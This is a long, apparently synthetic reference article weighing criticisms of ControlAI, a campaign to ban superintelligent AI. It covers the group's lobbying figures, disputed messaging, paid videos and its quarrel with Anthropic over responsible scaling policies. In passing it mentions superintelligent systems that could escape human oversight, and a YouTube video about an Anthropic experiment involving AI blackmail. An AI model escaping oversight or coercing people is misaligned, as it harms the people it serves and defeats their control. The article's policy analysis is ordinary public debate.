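# Criticisms of ControlAI and its replies

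## What ControlAI is and what it asks for

ControlAI is a London-based campaign group that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, though several AI companies are trying. ControlAI is concerned about extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. The broader term "existential risk" also includes permanent, civilisation-wide loss that some people might survive.

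ControlAI began in October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, is still its chief executive. Gabriel Alfour, co-founder and chief technology officer of the AI company Conjecture, told a Canadian House of Commons committee that he "also helped found ControlAI". Connor Leahy leads ControlAI's American work from Washington and has testified to the Canadian Senate as its United States Director.

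In Britain, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee, a common legal form for nonprofits, with guarantors instead of shareholders. It is not a registered charity. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts. It lists donations as its main source of income in the German Bundestag's lobby register.

*ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) put ControlAI's staff at fewer than 15 people, with one each in Canada and Germany. About three work full-time on British lawmakers, according to lgonza (2026), a pseudonymous author who compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns. The comparison discloses that lgonza, an ally of ControlAI, belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft.

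### Why it wants a ban

In ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the text of its homepage in August 2026, the argument has four steps:

1. Superintelligent AI would be more powerful than any individual, company or nation.
2. AI is developing so fast that superintelligence could arrive before 2030.
3. Nobody has a method for containing or controlling such a system.
4. Its development anywhere could therefore cause human extinction, so countries must coordinate to stop anyone from creating it.

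The case for a ban depends mostly on the lack of any method for controlling ASI. Someone who expects researchers to find one in time can accept the rest of the argument and still oppose a ban. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour reply in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that experts have various complicated ideas for building ASI safely, but none has broad support. They argue that the one thing most experts can agree on is that ASI will not kill us if we don't build it. This agreement is limited, since a researcher can accept that point and still think that ASI is worth the risk or that a ban would fail.

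ControlAI wants a legal ban on developing superintelligence, first in national law and then by international agreement. Miotti and colleagues acknowledge that a ban would, at a minimum, significantly slow the improvement of general-purpose AI, deprive countries of economic and military advantages, and require expensive pressure on any state that refused to join. Powerful AI would still exist under the ban. Miotti has left open whether people might one day develop superintelligence safely under better institutions, and regards a global ban as the precondition for any such attempt.

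Many people who share the worry do incremental safety work instead, through model evaluations, government AI institutes, company safety teams and modest regulation. ControlAI's leaders expect half-measures to fail. They believe only a widespread understanding of extinction risk specifically would give governments the resolve to accept the drawbacks of a ban. For the same reason, ControlAI declines to support moratoriums on AI data centres, which in its view do not address that risk.

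### Three early campaigns

ControlAI did not start with this single focus. Between October 2023 and mid-2024 it ran three campaigns in quick succession.

At the time of the Bletchley summit, ControlAI was campaigning against responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which AI companies voluntarily tie further development to safety measures as their models become more capable. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes RSPs as cautious in appearance only, and as a licence for companies to keep scaling up their models without limits. The summit's communiqué did not endorse RSPs, and ControlAI lists this among its achievements. But governments negotiated the text among themselves, and the lack of an endorsement is little evidence of who prevented one. ControlAI was already interested in a ban. Its poll with YouGov found that 60% of the British public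 favoured a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) shared the result with other activists that autumn.

In November and December 2023, ControlAI campaigned against a late proposal to exempt foundation models from the EU's AI Act. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Negotiators were considering the exemption, but the final Act did not include it. ControlAI again claims the outcome as a victory in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, though its campaign lasted only weeks in a legislative process that began in 2021.

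The deepfake campaign ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and was by far the longest of the three. ControlAI defined deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos of people who have not consented, which a reasonable person would take for real. The group wanted to ban them across the whole supply chain. According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 UK legislators endorsed the policy, and the group drafted bills for Britain and the US and assembled a coalition of organisations mostly from outside the AI risk field. Critics still object to the campaign as a misleading way for people worried about extinction to seek influence.

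ControlAI changed course in late 2024. That October Miotti published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan for preventing superintelligence, and joined Leahy and Alfour in writing *The Compendium*, which argues at length that superintelligence threatens extinction. Miotti and colleagues write that since the end of that year ControlAI has worked exclusively on extinction risk from superintelligence. They call the deepfake campaign sincere and say they are proud of it, but their thinking has changed. As a warning, they cite the environmental movement, which they believe gathered anyone with warm feelings about the environment and ended up opposing useful measures such as nuclear power. ControlAI now treats it as a failure if its staff spend time promoting concerns about job loss, "AI ethics" or autonomous weapons.

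### The Direct Institutional Plan

In March 2025, ControlAI named its new strategy the Direct Institutional Plan, or DIP. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes two steps. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then brief every relevant person in the democratic process and ask each to take a public position. The policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on precursors such as automated AI research, a licensing system for advanced AI, and a requirement that companies show, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities.

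ControlAI spends much of its effort on backbench lawmakers, even though ministers and diplomats negotiate treaties, because it thinks the executive branch seldom takes a bold position unprompted. In its view, the executive responds to legislators, the press, voters and the private conversations of officials, and a ban becomes possible when enough of these influences favor it. Miotti and colleagues think the main obstacle is ignorance, since no one has ever explained extinction risk to most of the lawmakers they meet.

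In practice the plan works like a sales funnel, a comparison that ControlAI itself makes. lgonza lists five stages.

**Outreach.** Staff write to lawmakers they have no connection to. Supporters also email their own representatives through ControlAI's website, but lgonza attributes only about five to ten UK signatures to these emails. lgonza also says ControlAI began its campaign in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. This is hard to reconcile with the 64 legislators who had endorsed its deepfake policy only months before, although the staff who ran the new campaign may not have used those contacts.

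**Briefing.** One or two staff members meet the lawmaker and explain what superintelligence is and why it might cause extinction. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the first months of this work, up to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the people she briefed were MPs, and a similar share sat in the House of Lords. The rest came from the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

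At the end of the meeting, staff ask the lawmaker to support the campaign statement, a short text whose wording differs by country. In the pilot, more than one in three agreed. By May 2026 the rate was about 48.5%, excluding people who signed without a meeting. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, which would yield around 80 signatures at that rate. It had 125, so a sizeable group had signed without a meeting.

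**Public declaration.** ControlAI then hopes that the lawmaker will address the subject publicly, for example in a parliamentary speech, an op-ed or an interview with a major outlet. It counts a declaration only if its staff briefed the person beforehand and the person explicitly mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. In the UK, it had counted 21 declarations when there were about 120 signatures, so at most 21 people had spoken out in this way.

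Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI's results in Parliament so far include two debates in the House of Lords, an amendment on emergency shutdown powers, and a private member's bill against superintelligence, which ControlAI drew up and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced.

ControlAI cites lawmakers' signatures more often than any other measure. Miotti and colleagues like this measure because it is a concrete number that a new graduate can work to raise without misleading anyone about progress. Its significance depends on what the lawmakers have signed.

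### What the statements commit lawmakers to

The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This alludes to a one-sentence declaration published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The second says that specialised AI is good for growth, innovation and public services, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third asks the UK to deliver on an existing promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

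The statement does not include a call for a ban. A lawmaker could sign it while favouring licences, compulsory testing or some other rule that lets development continue. Signatories also do not have to state that they themselves expect AI to threaten extinction, because the sentence about extinction reports what other people have said. They do claim in their own name that superintelligence would compromise security. That is a strong claim, and it fits with a ban but does not require one.

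The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is much closer to the group's own goal. It defines superintelligent AI as systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Signatories want protection from its development to be a national security priority. They also call on the Canadian government to seek an international agreement, with verification, that would "prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". ControlAI adapted this text for Germany, but the English edition of the German *Campaign Statement* still says that Canada "should negotiate".

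So Canadian signatories have endorsed a ban by signing, but British signatories have not. Some British signatories have gone further than the statement. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that a prohibition is something "on which all governments should be able to agree" (Browne, 2026). His commentary is also a good example of the public declarations that ControlAI hopes for. But the homepage puts the British total just below a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a reader who doesn't open the statement could easily think that all those lawmakers support a ban.

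### How many have signed

| Country | Public supporters | Date | Does the text ask for a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | more than 125 | August 2026 | No |
| Canada | more than 30 | August 2026 | Yes |
| Germany | 1 named | undated | Yes |

The British total passed 100 in December 2025, when Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* covered the campaign. By 5 May 2026 it was 125, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. lgonza calculates that this is roughly 9% of all UK parliamentarians. The published figure had barely changed by 30 July, when Fortune (2026) gave it as more than 125 in an article on Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, who is leading the push for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat.

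ControlAI's Canadian campaign began in 2026 with the support of more than 30 MPs and senators, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI names 12 of them individually, including Liberals, Conservatives and several senators. A thirteenth entry, for Martin Champoux, represents every Bloc Québécois MP, so more than half of the Canadian supporters seem to have joined through one party's collective endorsement.

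In the United States, ControlAI reports briefings instead of signatures. It says it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025, and Miotti and colleagues write that it had met 18 members of Congress in person. On its homepage, ControlAI reports briefing more than 400 lawmakers across all four countries since November 2024.

The disputes about ControlAI concern its honesty with lawmakers and the public, its quarrel with the AI companies, whether its campaign can work, and whether the campaign harms other safety work. On the quarrel with the AI companies, critics point to ControlAI's own roots in Conjecture.

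## Does its public messaging mislead or exaggerate?

Critics of ControlAI's messaging make three charges: that some of its claims were false or slanted, that it hid its real motive, and that warning the public about extinction is alarmist in itself. Each needs its own evidence, because a campaigner's sincerity doesn't determine whether its claims are accurate.

### The Amodei banner

The clearest case of a slanted claim dates from ControlAI's early campaigning. In 2023 the banner on its X account showed Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, with the words "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction." Amodei had given a range of perhaps 10 to 25% for the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole.

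ControlAI made Amodei's claim more frightening by replacing his range with its highest figure and replacing catastrophe with extinction. The second change matters more. Some catastrophes on that scale would leave survivors, so his probability of extinction could be no higher than his probability of catastrophe, and might be far lower. A one in four chance of extinction follows from his highest figure only if every such catastrophe would kill everyone.

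The critic who objected to the banner suggested using "one in six", roughly the middle of the range, and "global catastrophe" instead. The critic worked for an organisation that received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, but was not hostile to the people behind ControlAI and hoped their safety research would go well.

Amodei did sign the Center for AI Safety's declaration on extinction in May 2023, so ControlAI could fairly have said he took the risk seriously. But the declaration gives no probability, and the banner was misleading. ControlAI's current British campaign statement, which alludes to the same declaration, is more careful and doesn't attribute a probability to anyone.

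### The deepfake campaign

Oliver Habryka made a more serious accusation, that ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes was in bad faith. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. He made the accusation in the comments under *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), an essay by ControlAI's co-founder, Alfour.

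Habryka thought the campaign's web page was misleading. He thought it greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, cited "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and relied on atmosphere rather than argument. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and mostly wanted to slow AI down. He offered to persuade its founders, if they did believe in the campaign, that substantial regulation of AI to stop deepfakes would fail any cost-benefit test that left extinction aside. Another commenter was glad that ControlAI had dropped the subject, saying that a focus on current issues often leads people into dishonest scaremongering.

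Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone, and answered most of this point by point. On the supposed lack of arguments, he quoted the page itself. It warned that people often use deepfakes for sexual abuse material, fraud and harassment, and that anyone with internet access can make one from a single photo or ten seconds of speech. He restated the case for a more analytical audience:

- Deepfakes make identity theft and scams much easier.
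- People can use them to make pornography of someone who never consented.
- They are so easy to make that they will become ubiquitous once capable models are public.
- They threaten people who post little about themselves online.

He added that the fuller argument was in a separate report, because a campaign's front page is for the general public. In response to the charge of exaggeration, he asked how large a problem Habryka thought ControlAI had claimed, and which passages had given that impression. He invited Habryka to make the cost-benefit case, but complained that nobody had sent it to him while the campaign was running.

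Alfour was right that the page contained some arguments. The exchange did not settle the charge about statistics, because Habryka did not identify a bad figure and Alfour did not defend any. The cost-benefit question is a policy disagreement, and ControlAI could be wrong about it without having deceived anybody.

Habryka was only guessing about ControlAI's motive. In April 2026, ControlAI called the campaign sincere and said it still believes that deepfakes need legislation. But Alfour wrote in his essay that ControlAI started with short-lived campaigns "to get things going funding-wise". This suggests that the harm from deepfakes was not the whole reason for campaigning against them, though a need for money is compatible with sincere concern and is a different motive from the one Habryka suspected.

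In the same discussion, Alfour also argued that someone who believes in extinction risk and works in AI policy is dishonest if they do not make that belief abundantly clear. ControlAI met this demanding standard in part. According to the description of the podcast episode *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*, the group's website listed deepfakes, scaling and foundation models side by side as things to control. A curious visitor could therefore see that ControlAI had wider aims, but a legislator who had heard only about deepfakes might not have known. Neither man brought up what ControlAI told the 64 legislators who endorsed its deepfake policy, which would be much better evidence than guesses about its founders' state of mind.

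### The charge of "strategic conflation"

By mid-2026 ControlAI's leaders faced a broader accusation of being "quite consistently deceptive and engaged in strategic conflation of AI existential risk". Miotti quotes these words in a reply without naming their author, and his quotation leaves out what the leaders had supposedly conflated with existential risk. Habryka may have written them, since Miotti complains in another comment that Habryka "has made vague accusations against ControlAI for years". The accusation is presumably that ControlAI conflated extinction with more popular worries, such as deepfakes, to win support.

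Miotti answered that ControlAI's leaders had talked about extinction consistently for years, and listed eleven dated public statements. The list begins with Leahy addressing the House of Lords in September 2023 and debating at the Cambridge Union that October. It also includes *The Compendium* and *A Narrow Path* from October 2024, an op-ed in TIME a year later, and testimony to Canadian parliamentary committees. The last entries, from May 2026, are appearances on Al Jazeera and the BBC and a Spectator op-ed.

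Miotti's list rebuts the charge that ControlAI hid its fear of extinction, since it had explained that fear to the House of Lords. The list is weaker against the charge of conflation, because it has no entry between October 2023 and October 2024, and the whole deepfake campaign took place in those twelve months. The gap does not prove that ControlAI was silent about extinction during that time. Miotti offered only "a few examples", and the list is equally empty for most of the following year, when ControlAI says it was working only on extinction. Even a complete list would not settle the matter, because a group can warn about extinction on one platform while campaigning about deepfakes on another for reasons it does not disclose.

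Miotti also claims that he and his colleagues were "essentially the first ones to systematically talk about it in mainstream media". This is generous, since the Center for AI Safety's statement made international news five months before ControlAI existed, although Miotti is also counting work he and Leahy did before then.

His better argument concerns what ControlAI does now. It names extinction on its homepage and in the campaign text that lawmakers support, so it can hardly be passing that concern off as something else. He asked his accusers for specific examples with sources, and the accusation as he quotes it contains none. The closest current example involves blurring two policies rather than two risks. The homepage puts its count of British supporters beneath a call for a ban, but the supporters' statement does not call for one. Visitors today are more likely to be misled by that page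 than by anything ControlAI once published on deepfakes.

### Paid videos

Much of ControlAI's message now reaches the public through online creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes how AI safety groups recruit and pay them. It reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored on SciShow, a science channel hosted by Hank Green, drew 1.8 million. Miotti told the paper that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people, himself included, get much of their information from creators. By April 2026 ControlAI counted 14 such collaborations, some paid and some free.

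ControlAI has exaggerated on YouTube, which rewards it. One of the videos it made with creators is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title is much less sober than ControlAI's briefings for lawmakers, though nobody will take it literally. The incentive to exaggerate is strong across the genre. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a video on an Anthropic experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views.

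ControlAI paid for the warning in the SciShow episode, but Green, who presented it, doubts the group's central claim. In a statement to the paper, he wrote that he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us" but takes the opposing views seriously. He explained that he wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, some of them with critics of AI hype.

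ControlAI's sponsorship would be deceptive if viewers had no way of knowing who paid, but it was visible enough for hostile videos to criticize it. On the other side of the debate, The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) accuses Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of a pro-industry super PAC, of running undisclosed influencer ads on TikTok and Instagram. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the big technology companies, and its press release draws on a WIRED investigation.

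Two YouTube videos attack the SciShow episode's content. *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* disputes the episode's comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project and calls its focus on extinction "industry propaganda". The sequel, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, by a software professional who has worked in the field since the 1980s, extends the criticism to several other channels. Its most specific complaint is that SciShow quoted the Center for AI Safety's declaration but left out a separate appeal for international "red lines" on AI. The sequel lists several Nobel laureates who signed only the red lines appeal, including Jennifer Doudna, John Hopfield and Daron Acemoglu. The omission made expert concern look more concentrated on extinction than it is. Still, not signing a declaration does not necessarily mean rejecting it, and Geoffrey Hinton, a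 Nobel laureate in physics, signed both.

Other parts of the attack do not apply well to ControlAI. The sequel accuses the channels of spreading a myth that nobody can stop or regulate AI, but ControlAI's campaign is based on the belief that governments can.

### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a more careful case that AI companies benefit from apocalyptic warnings in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He compares them with cigarette makers, who responded to the threat of regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. AI executives, he argues, instead point to enormous future harms, which makes present ones look small and lets the companies pose as the only people able to control what they build. He criticizes the companies and does not discuss ControlAI.

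Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, supports this with a sequence of events. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 discussed AI risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the language of the extinction declaration, praised the industry's voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. This order of events suggests but does not show that fear of extinction caused the retreat. ControlAI was campaigning against weakening the Act at the time.

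The companies' political spending is also evidence against the idea that campaigners like ControlAI are working in their interest. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors call AI safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The super PACs also allege that the regulation these advocates want would favour one company, Anthropic, but a ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic from building it too.

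Kayser-Bril's other point is that extinction has displaced documented problems, such as deepfakes, that politicians were already discussing. This is harder for ControlAI to answer. It gave up its own campaign on deepfakes and has deliberately left present harms to others. How much damage this does depends on whether lawmakers who take up one AI issue neglect the rest. The public, at least, does not seem distracted. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

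That finding also counts against a claim by David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser. According to Fortune (2025), he said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires had manufactured public distrust of AI with $1 billion, citing research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture. If campaigners about extinction had created the distrust, extinction would presumably rank higher among people's worries. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has gone further and blamed incendiary "doomer" rhetoric for a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Both men were talking about a whole movement, and neither accusation rests on anything ControlAI published.

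Whether the warnings are alarmist depends mainly on whether they are true. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. ControlAI's rhetoric leaves little room for that view. Miotti writes in his Spectator op-ed, *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, that AI is accelerating beyond anyone's ability to control it. But some of the people who build these systems are just as worried. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

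A sceptic who shares Kayser-Bril's view could read Hubinger's figure as more of the industry's strategy, though a colleague's angry resignation is unlikely to be marketing. The figure is one researcher's estimate and doesn't prove that the danger is real, but it does mean that ControlAI's message is within the range of what informed people believe. Because Hubinger himself spoke of extinction, the group also no longer needs to alter anyone's words to make its point, as it did in 2023 when it turned Amodei's "catastrophically wrong" into extinction.

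### Polarisation and the anti-technology worry

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing into the opposing camps has polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it, when they need to pay attention to AI's effects on civil rights. ControlAI is one of the groups spending that money. Its support in Britain and Canada crosses party lines, which is some evidence that its campaign has not polarised those parliaments. It has no comparable list of supporters in the United States, the country Hickok was describing.

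Some people who sympathise with ControlAI worry about what the fear will lead to. One reader of its fundraising plan asked what would happen if the coalition that won a ban on superintelligence included a general anti-technology faction that then gained power and tried to ban other things. Miotti agreed this could happen and called it a bad outcome, though better than extinction. He said this is one reason ControlAI keeps its messaging focused on superintelligence and avoids what he calls "omnicause anti-technologism".

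ControlAI's conduct since late 2024 mostly supports his claim. The British campaign statement praises specialised AI, and the group has refused to join the popular opposition to data centres, even though joining might gain it allies. The paid videos guard less well against misunderstanding, because someone who clicks on a title about AI killing them may never see the distinction between superintelligence and the specialised systems that ControlAI wants to keep.

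## Its case against AI companies, and its own roots in one

ControlAI accuses the leading AI companies of using talk of safety to escape binding rules. A company that writes its own safety policy can rewrite it when the policy becomes expensive. Politicians who see such a policy may decide that someone is already handling the problem and put off legislating. And if company leaders fear extinction in private but say something milder in public, lawmakers never learn how worried those leaders are. In 2023, Leahy said responsible scaling existed so that politicians could go home and say "We have done something", when "the actual policy is nothing".

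The companies also lobby openly. Miotti cites nearly $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025. The spending shows how much regulation matters to the industry, but not that the safety policies are part of the same effort.

### The opt-out claim

During its 2023 campaign, ControlAI told readers that an RSP such as Anthropic's lets a company "opt-out of any safety agreements" once it judges that a rival may reach "godlike AI" first. The critic who objected to the Amodei banner compared this claim with the policy Anthropic had published that September, in which the closest passage was quite different.

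| | ControlAI's description | Anthropic's 2023 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival company may win the race | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent |
| What the company may do | Opt out of any safety agreement | Loosen its restrictions substantially |
| Who takes part | The company alone | The company, in consultation with governments |
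| Public justification | None | A compelling case, made publicly as far as possible |

ControlAI's description was wrong. Ordinary commercial competition is not an extreme emergency, and ControlAI left out the role of governments. The clause did give Anthropic some discretion. The rogue state was only an example, Anthropic would judge for itself whether an emergency existed, and it promised to consult governments, not to obey them. Even so, the clause did not give it the right to drop the policy whenever a competitor pulled ahead.

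ControlAI also claimed that companies could "decide freely" when they were falling behind and then ignore their RSPs. The critic replied that Anthropic had promised to consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust, five people with no financial stake in the company, before changing the policy. Anthropic also hoped governments would eventually turn RSPs into regulation. The critic was undecided about whether RSPs were a good idea and conceded they might "turn out to be toothless".

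ControlAI makes another error on a page about the campaign that is still on its website. It claims that the major AI companies themselves admit to a "10-25% chance of wiping out humanity", but this range is Amodei's own estimate, and he gave it for a catastrophe, not for extinction.

### What Anthropic did with its policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that under the old policy, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The new version dropped that pledge. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections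 would set the pace". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a statement to Business Insider in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

This is close to what ControlAI had warned of in 2023. Anthropic gave up its most important limit because of competitors, not a rogue state, and it didn't need the emergency clause because it could rewrite the policy. The critic was right about what the 2023 text allowed, but ControlAI had correctly predicted that the text would not be enough to make Anthropic pause under pressure from rivals.

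Anthropic gave up less than the headlines implied. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis whose writers at first reacted rather negatively, notes that the company lowered none of its existing protections. It recast some stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on overall risk and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, and said it would match any competitor's protections that were more effective and about as easy to implement.

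Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees talking about revising the policy as they learned more, but never about keeping it only if other companies adopted similar ones. Defending Anthropic on the grounds that it had always reserved the right to make changes would concede ControlAI's main point, that companies can remove the limits they set for themselves.

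Anthropic has continued to revise its policy, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July. The changes listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026) include new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. The research threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expects to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner thinks both can be true, since one judgment is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. ControlAI objects to companies assessing themselves in this way, although in this case Anthropic concluded that it had crossed its own threshold.

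In the same policy, Anthropic provides for outside review of its risk reports, which partly answers that objection. But Anthropic wrote the review rules and can change them, as it has changed other parts of the policy.

Anthropic can also point to promises it has kept. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reports that in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to match what all the participants in its public bug bounty could find together. Voluntary goals can evidently produce useful work. But meeting a goal that costs little in sales shows little about what happens when safety and business conflict.

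### The charge of lying

Leahy and Alfour extended the accusation beyond the companies in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an essay from the time of the RSP campaign. It is about people who favor stopping work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches humans across most tasks. Many of them consider a stop politically impossible, so they promote weaker measures and keep their real view quiet. Leahy and Alfour call this lying. They define lying to include hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others, whatever the intention.

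Leahy and Alfour argue that the silence does practical harm. Because few people say openly that AGI work should stop, the few who do say it look like a fringe, and outsiders conclude that most experts accept further scaling. Amodei could then describe a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that promoted RSPs, could present them as a "pragmatic middle ground". Leahy and Alfour add that many company leaders privately say that AGI progress would stop in a saner world, but won't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race.

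Nobody else can check that last claim, since it rests on private conversations and the essay does not name the leaders. Several of them have spoken frankly in public about the danger, and ControlAI's own British campaign statement relies on such remarks when it cites heads of AI companies on extinction. But they have mostly not said that development should stop, and some may sincerely believe that it shouldn't.

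One reader objected that "lie" normally means stating a falsehood, and that stretching the word forces opponents to defend themselves against a loaded term. The same reader argued that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest. For example, someone who wants a $20 hourly minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more feasible, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference elsewhere. Another reader found the complaint about wording pedantic. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, one of the essay's authors was disappointed that people still insisted lies of omission are not lies.

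The minimum-wage example is a good answer to the essay's criticism of people who supported RSPs as a compromise and admitted wanting more, but not to its criticism of anyone who wanted a stop and gave lawmakers the opposite impression. OliviaJ took a similar middle position in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. She agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest, but thought the talk of lying and cowardice was misplaced. She used to rant in much the same way, and became more sympathetic to people who work with government after she moved to Washington.

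Others thought that Leahy and Alfour were ungrateful. One critic argued that chief executives who admit AI could be catastrophic make ControlAI's work far easier than it would be if Meta and Nvidia led the field and dismissed the risk as science fiction. Another worried that executives will stop making candid remarks if campaigners use them against them. A more sympathetic commenter answered that the public deserves to know when people are building something they think could end in disaster. Executives have not stopped so far. Three years later, Amodei (2026) was still writing about AI's serious risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

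### "Anthropic did not call for a pause"

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI builds itself", a post about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve other AI systems without human involvement. Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development. News outlets around the world reported that the company was urging a pause. Miotti replied the following week in ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*.

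He was right about the headline, since Anthropic wanted the option of a pause but did not propose to use it. Futurism quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced companies, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Even so, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treated the post as a new version of campaigners' 2023 call for a pause.

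Miotti went further, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of a deliberate public relations strategy in which they make vague statements about risk to worried audiences and optimistic ones to investors, without committing to anything. His better examples concern OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important, but by 2025 the company was warning that regulation would weaken America against China. It spent 2025 trying to override state AI laws, then in 2026 endorsed legislation in Illinois, including a bill that would largely shield it from liability. Miotti compares this to the conduct of the oil and tobacco industries. OpenAI's positions did change with the political climate, but that alone does not prove it planned to mislead.

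Miotti quotes selectively in his case against Anthropic. He wrote that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had sidestepped the danger of losing control of AI in a CNN interview. A reader of *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* on LessWrong posted the fuller exchange, in which Clark finished by asking "how do you maintain control over fleets of scientists" that are larger and faster than any before. Miotti also wrote that Clark, when asked about a slowdown, opened bluntly with "We're going to keep building it." He left out that Clark then compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and said that people might someday want to ease off.

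The same reader found one commitment in Anthropic's post, a promise to organise discussions about recursive self-improvement with policymakers and other companies and publish the results. The reader admitted it was weak, but Miotti had written that there were no commitments. Another commenter defended Anthropic's position, arguing that someone who expects AI to go well with sensible precautions can consistently want a brake for later and oppose using it now.

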